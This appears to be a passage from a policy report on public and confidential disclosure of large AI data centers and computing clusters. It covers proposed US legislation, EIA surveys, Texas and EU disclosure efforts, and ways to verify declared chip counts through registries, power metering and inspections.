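Government statisticians can also ask for information about large computing sites, but a lawsuit ended one attempt in 2024. The Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistics agency, began a compulsory survey of the electricity used by cryptocurrency miners, whose warehouses of specialised chips look much like AI data centers from outside. The agency had emergency approval to skip the usual public comment. A mining company and a Texas trade group sued that February, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the survey. Within weeks the agency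 agreed to abandon it and destroy the answers it had already received.

The agency lost on procedural grounds before a court had ruled on whether it could demand the information. The Commerce Department was more careful with its AI rule and asked for comments first, but because of the extra time this took, the rule was unfinished when the administration changed.

### Bills before Congress in December 2026

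Congress has three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The authors do not mention a duty to report clusters in their account of any of the three. The duties they describe fall on the developers of models:

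| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, and limits on the growth of capabilities or inputs |

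The SAFE AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to report their hardware. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and follow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious such input, and the center could hardly enforce a limit on it without knowing how much a company had used. Enforcing one would therefore require some reporting, but only from the developers it covered, and most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

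Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte and four other members. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the core of the Great American AI Act, turned into a bill within seven weeks. The bill's duties started with developers of models above 10^26 operations. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would receive registrations and incident reports and could increase the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The summary does not mention lowering them. If the Under Secretary can only raise them, the rules could keep up with cheaper hardware but not with developers learning to build equally dangerous models with less computing power. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

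Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the same center track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill addresses what models can do, whereas a reporting rule for clusters would show which companies had the hardware to train them.

The proposal most likely to put large private clusters on a public record is an environmental bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (H.R. 9183), which Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) sets out its terms. The bill covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses equipment for training or running AI and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 megawatts. Operators would report every year to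 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the "full range of environmental impacts", and the agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information.

A 2024 Senate bill on the same subject called only for a voluntary reporting system, designed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with no power threshold or penalties. The day after the House bill was introduced, Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version that would make reporting mandatory. It had four Democratic cosponsors.

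Fifty megawatts is a much lower threshold than the one Commerce proposed in 2024. Using the same power formula as before and a building overhead of 1.4, it corresponds to about 25,000 H100s:

| Rule | Threshold | H100s needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| EU energy directive | 500 kilowatts of IT power | About 350 |
| US export definition of a supercomputer, 2022 | 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, in a limited volume | About 1,700 |
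| H.R. 9183 | 50 megawatts for the whole facility | About 25,000 |
| Proposed US rule, 2024, in 8-bit | 10^20 operations per second | About 50,500 |
| Proposed US rule, 2024, in 16-bit | 10^20 operations per second | About 101,000 |

A power threshold avoids the need to agree on a numerical precision. An electricity company knows a customer's peak load, and a regulator could compare the operator's figure with it. However, a site with newer, more efficient chips can do more computing before it reaches 50 megawatts. The part of Eagle that Microsoft entered in the TOP500 would need only about 29 megawatts, but the bill counts the whole facility.

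If the published reports included annual electricity use, researchers like those at Epoch AI could replace some of their estimates with measurements, though they would still have to infer which chips the data centers used. How much the EPA published would depend on how it interpreted "confidential commercial information". The Commerce Department withheld its full 1999 report on exported computers on similar grounds, and data center operators could argue that their power use reveals their plans to competitors.

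Enforcement would be slow by the standards of this industry. If an operator failed to report, the EPA would first have to seek corrective action, and it could impose a penalty only if no report had arrived six months after the due date. The first Colossus cluster doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 chips in about that time. The bill does not set the size of the penalty or give the agency extra money to collect or check the reports.

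*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a separate draft that would let states choose to receive data center operators' disclosures directly, ask for more information and impose fines. The draft does not identify a federal regulator to collect penalties in states that decline. Operators could therefore face strict enforcement in one state and almost none in another.

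Members of Congress agree more readily about data centers' electricity costs. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a measure asking state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Broadband Breakfast reports that Senate Democrats then blocked it in a 57 to 43 vote. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Barragán sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees considering H.R. 9183.

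## Public list, confidential filing or outside audit

Texas has tried two kinds of disclosure on the same data center projects. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit in 2026, and ERCOT, which runs most of the state's power grid, surveyed the developers. ERCOT released its questions in September and was also checking whether projects were ready to build (Weber, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, 2026). It then asked developers for permission to publish their answers (KWBU, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*, 2026). By 3 December, only six of more than 400 projects had agreed (Foxhall, *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details*, 2026).

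That is fewer than 1.5%. The request was new and covered water use and noise as well as electricity, so more developers may still agree. But a public list of AI clusters that depended on consent would probably be very short at first.

### Four forms of disclosure

| Form | What the owner gains | What the owner gives up | What the public learns | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary public ranking | Publicity at a time of its choosing | Secrecy about the clusters it enters | Exact figures, from willing owners only | Anyone, if the entry has enough detail |
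| Confidential report to a regulator | Protection from competitors | Staff time, and some risk of a leak | Little, unless the regulator acts on it | The regulator |
| Report published late, in bands or in totals | Protection for its current, exact figures | Some secrecy about its size | Trends and rough sizes | The agency that collects it |
| Figure checked by an independent body | Credibility | Privacy of its sites and records | How far to trust a figure | The independent body |

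A voluntary ranking of AI clusters could avoid the TOP500's main burden, the benchmark run, by accepting the number and type of chips instead. Anyone could then calculate the peak speed. But the compilers would not have the test output that makes a TOP500 entry hard to invent. They would also miss many sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that companies can choose to disclose where their data centers are, as Google does in a directory, and that existing listings vary in completeness and accuracy.

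Companies find a confidential report easier to accept. Two business groups commented on the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, and neither asked the department to drop it. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, wanted reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, a safer way to submit them than email, and an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also asked for confidentiality, the exemption and annual reports. Both thought the department's estimate that reporting would take each company about 333 hours a year was too low.

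The latest federal plan would publish only aggregate figures, as a confidentiality law requires. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), whose survey of cryptocurrency miners collapsed in 2024, proposed an annual survey of every US data center with at least 1 megawatt of IT capacity. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects 1,400 responses a year, taking 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each.

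The EIA has prepared for this more carefully than it did in 2024. In March 2026 it announced voluntary pilot surveys in three regions, where it had identified 196 companies with data centers (EIA, 2026). In April Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) announced that the agency planned to make the national survey mandatory. It is unclear from the November notice whether it will do so.

Totals covering 1,400 data centers hide individual figures much better than totals covering a handful of large clusters. If only two companies reported clusters in a state, each could subtract its own figure from the state's total and learn the other's. A regulator would have to withhold such totals, which would often include the largest sites.

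A public list that gave computing capacity in bands, such as "100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents", would identify individual sites. Epoch AI expects most of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth in either direction, a range whose top is about twice its bottom. Bands wider than that would tell the public little new about the sites Epoch AI covers, but the list could still add sites that Epoch AI has not found.

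A publication delay protects owners more when the industry grows faster. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold to 2.5-fold a year, depending on the method. At that rate, the largest cluster on a list published a year late would have roughly 40 to 50% of the current leader's speed. The delay would barely affect a researcher studying long-run growth, but an official who wanted to know who could train a larger model this winter would learn very little.

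An independent check can accompany any of the other forms. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare checking AI hardware to a tax audit, which finds evasion after the event. The comparison suits a disclosure scheme because a tax office inspects few returns closely and relies on the possibility of an audit to keep other taxpayers honest.

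An audit can also help the owner. When Anthropic announced that most of its 2026 models had used fewer than 10^26 operations, outsiders could judge the claim only by the company's motives. An auditor with access to its records could have confirmed the figure without publishing anything else.

### The case for publishing

Grid planners have the most practical need for better figures. In *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data*, Sattler (2026), an energy modeler at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that poor information about the number, size and location of data centers could leave electricity customers paying for unneeded fossil-fuel plants.

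Writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov (2026) makes a similar case in *Information is Power* and wants Congress to require reports on each facility. She describes an incident in Virginia in which voltage fluctuations made 60 data centers switch to their own generators. Demand on the grid fell so suddenly that operators had to cut power plant output to prevent wider outages. Maksimov also wants separate figures for training and *inference* (running a finished model for users). Power demand during training can jump or drop in under a second, while demand from inference is steadier and follows users' daily habits.

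A grid operator could get all of this from a confidential report, so grid planning alone is a weak argument for publication. Publication matters more to outsiders like Sattler who want to test a utility's forecast. If only the utility and its regulator have the figures, customers cannot easily challenge a decision to build a power plant.

The accountability argument does require named sites. Representative Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October 2026. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the EIA would have to collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers, including their owners, energy and water use, and supply costs that could reach utility customers. Operators would also have to disclose whether facility owners had signed nondisclosure agreements with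 public officials, and companies could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Vindman argued that residents deserve to know who is building near them and whether they are paying for it. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had asked for the mandatory survey partly so that the public could see whether technology companies were keeping promises to pay their share of utility costs, which national totals could not show for any one company.

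Maksimov also argues from the history of the EIA. During the 1973 oil embargo, the federal government relied on figures that energy companies supplied voluntarily, and the public did not trust them. A senator told a hearing in 1974 that citizens were asking, "is there really a shortage of oil?" Congress created an agency to collect energy data that year, and it created the EIA's predecessor in 1976.

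Estimates about AI vary enough to produce similar distrust. Maksimov cites figures from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours for the electricity used by one query to a language model. Epoch AI says it publishes its own estimates to help the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the scale of construction, which it called opaque until then.

### Objections and replies

Companies' most common objection is that a report would reveal trade secrets. CCIA called the information in the proposed US reports "extremely sensitive". In Europe, *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had secured the clause that keeps figures for individual data centers confidential. Both had requested an identical new article in the law, according to The Journal, an Irish news site. A month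 later, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause as "unlawful" because they thought it broke EU rules on public access to information (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

The best reply is that competitors can already see much of what the clause protects. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI used public records and overhead images to estimate one American site at roughly 691 megawatts. A rival could do the same or read Epoch AI's database.

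Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish declaring what hardware a company owns from declaring how the company uses it. In their scheme, a declaration of use would contain model weights (a model's parameters) and training code, which are an AI company's most valuable property. They consider a declaration of ownership, which would describe data centers, less useful to competitors.

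The trade-secret objection is therefore weak against publishing a large site's power capacity. It is stronger against publishing the chip type and installation date, since these help a rival estimate when the next model will arrive. The objection to publishing Maksimov's split between training and inference is of middling strength, because the split would reveal a company's priorities but not its code.

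Data center owners also worry about security. Some hide the locations of planned sites "for security reasons and/or for competitive advantage", a phrase Sattler quotes. Baker and colleagues consider whether an enemy could use ownership declarations to choose military targets. They reply that the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and that states could reduce the risk through deterrence and physical protection.

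This precedent only partly fits, because the two governments told each other and not the public, and a company cannot deter an attack the way a nuclear power can. But a public list could omit street addresses, and hiding the address of a site visible from a public road does very little to protect it.

The owners who fear that disclosure will invite sanctions are mainly Chinese, and some of them have kept their fastest machines off the TOP500. Their fear is reasonable, since the US government cited Sugon's own public statements when it put the company on the Entity List. Reporting confidentially to their own government would avoid this problem, but other countries would learn nothing.

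Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of AI. An owner who opened its sites to inspection would then gain access to chips instead of risking the loss of it. This incentive would be weaker for a country that can make its own chips, and LineShine's Chinese processors suggest that China is moving in that direction.

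Publishing figures could also encourage a race. The National Research Council worried about a supercomputer arms race after the Earth Simulator, and a public ranking of AI companies could likewise push their boards and investors to compete.

But secrecy can also encourage a race. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. Rumours may also exaggerate what a rival has, and both times Anthropic corrected outside estimates, it revised them downward. A ranking probably encourages competition more than the same figures in a statistical report, so a government worried about a race could publish the figures without ranking the owners.

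### Where the supercomputer comparison breaks down

El Capitan is a single machine at one site, and its price and purpose are public. An AI company buys or rents its capacity privately, at many sites, and can switch chips between training models and answering customers' questions. A ranking entry could therefore show how much capacity the company had for training only if it also reported how the company was dividing its chips on that date.

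Outsiders usually learn the owner and site of a laboratory machine together, but the owner of an AI chip is probably easier to find than its building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used Epoch AI's data to trace AI chips and found that outsiders could attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million, or 78%, to an owner. The sites that Epoch AI had identified at that point housed only 15%. Its coverage of sites has since risen to 46% of computing power.

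Companies' own reports are often too broad to be useful. Maksimov cites a 2024 study of 13 major operators, of which only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported on their data centers separately from the rest of the business.

The TOP500 ranks each machine separately, which suits AI companies badly. A dated figure for each company's total capacity, with its large sites listed separately, would be more informative. It would have to distinguish owners from tenants, or Amazon and Anthropic might both count the New Carlisle data center. It would also need frequent updates, since a supercomputing laboratory runs much the same machine for years, while xAI's first Colossus doubled in about six months. Companies that spread hardware over several sites can also fall below a reporting threshold that applies to a single cluster.

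Other lessons from the supercomputer rankings do carry over to AI. Owners still decide what to disclose according to what they stand to gain or lose, as the response in Texas suggests. Several related figures are also still much harder to falsify than one. Outsiders could test El Capitan's entry because its speed, problem size and memory had to agree. If an AI company had to report the number and type of its chips along with its peak power demand, anyone with those figures could do a similar check.

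### Checking a declared figure

A regulator who receives a declaration of 100,000 H100s at one site needs to know whether the chips are there and whether the company has others it didn't declare. Chip sales records help with the second question. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. With production this concentrated, a regulator could start from the number of chips produced and subtract those that owners had declared.

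A *chip registry*, which records each chip's owner and location, would make this routine. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. The eighth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, proposes a global registry of the compute supply and a chain of custody for chips. In comments on the 2024 US rule, Chaudhry (2024) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, suggested a domestic registry for large collections of hardware. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique ID and auditing a random sample. Outsiders have already tried a rough version of the method by comparing manufacturers' sales with known sites.

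Electricity metering can test whether a declaration is physically plausible. Under Pilz and colleagues' formula, 100,000 H100s and the computing equipment around them need about 142 megawatts at peak. Cooling and other overheads raise the site's total to 156–199 megawatts, depending on the assumption about the building. If the electricity company's meter recorded a peak of 300 megawatts, the owner would need to explain the difference, though the extra equipment might not be for AI. A 20% error in the number of chips could easily go unnoticed.

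The regulator would also need to know the chip type, because Colossus 2 has about 2.6 times as much computing capacity per watt as Huawei's site at Horinger. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection but notes that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation. No published study gives its false-alarm rate.

Site visits can confirm that chips are where the owner declared them. American officials checked exported computers this way in the late 1990s, but a visit could not reveal what a computer was calculating. Belfield suggests an automated test for undeclared training runs. An auditor would send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with such a run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was calculating.

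*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would put declared clusters under continuous on-site verification. This would include measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and inspectors would rerun some declared work to confirm it. The draft cites the IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance as a precedent. A scheme in which companies only reported how many chips they had would not need such intrusive checks.

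Baker and colleagues designed their proposal for an international agreement too. They focus on the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months, and describe six largely independent *layers* of verification. Each layer should be able to reveal a violation on its own:

| Layer | How it would work | How far people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but probably not secure enough |
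| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs new devices and analysis methods |
| Sensors on chips | Power readings and similar measurements show whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Needs new sensors and analysis methods |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Precedents in other fields, and ready to use |
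| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Precedents in other fields |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence themselves | Long-established |

The closest thing to a trial of the chip layer is a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute used existing security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit. The features are meant to keep the evaluator from seeing the model's weights and the developer from seeing the test. The pilot did not measure cluster size. Ansari cites an estimate that full metering in chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

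*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to check a whole cluster at the link between the data center and the outside world, instead of watching each chip. It does not deal with undeclared clusters.

The layers that depend on people are the easiest to start with. Employees could report omissions as well as false numbers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary reporting channel for individual staff and third parties under the 2024 rule, and Chaudhry proposed a confidential one for workers. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

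Omissions are the hardest problem for all these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think regulators could still control declared sites and newly made chips under a low threshold, but that hidden sites become too hard to find as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner in their count, 1.12 million were in the Chinese total and 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Until regulators can account for most of those chips, they cannot tell whether the declarations are complete.
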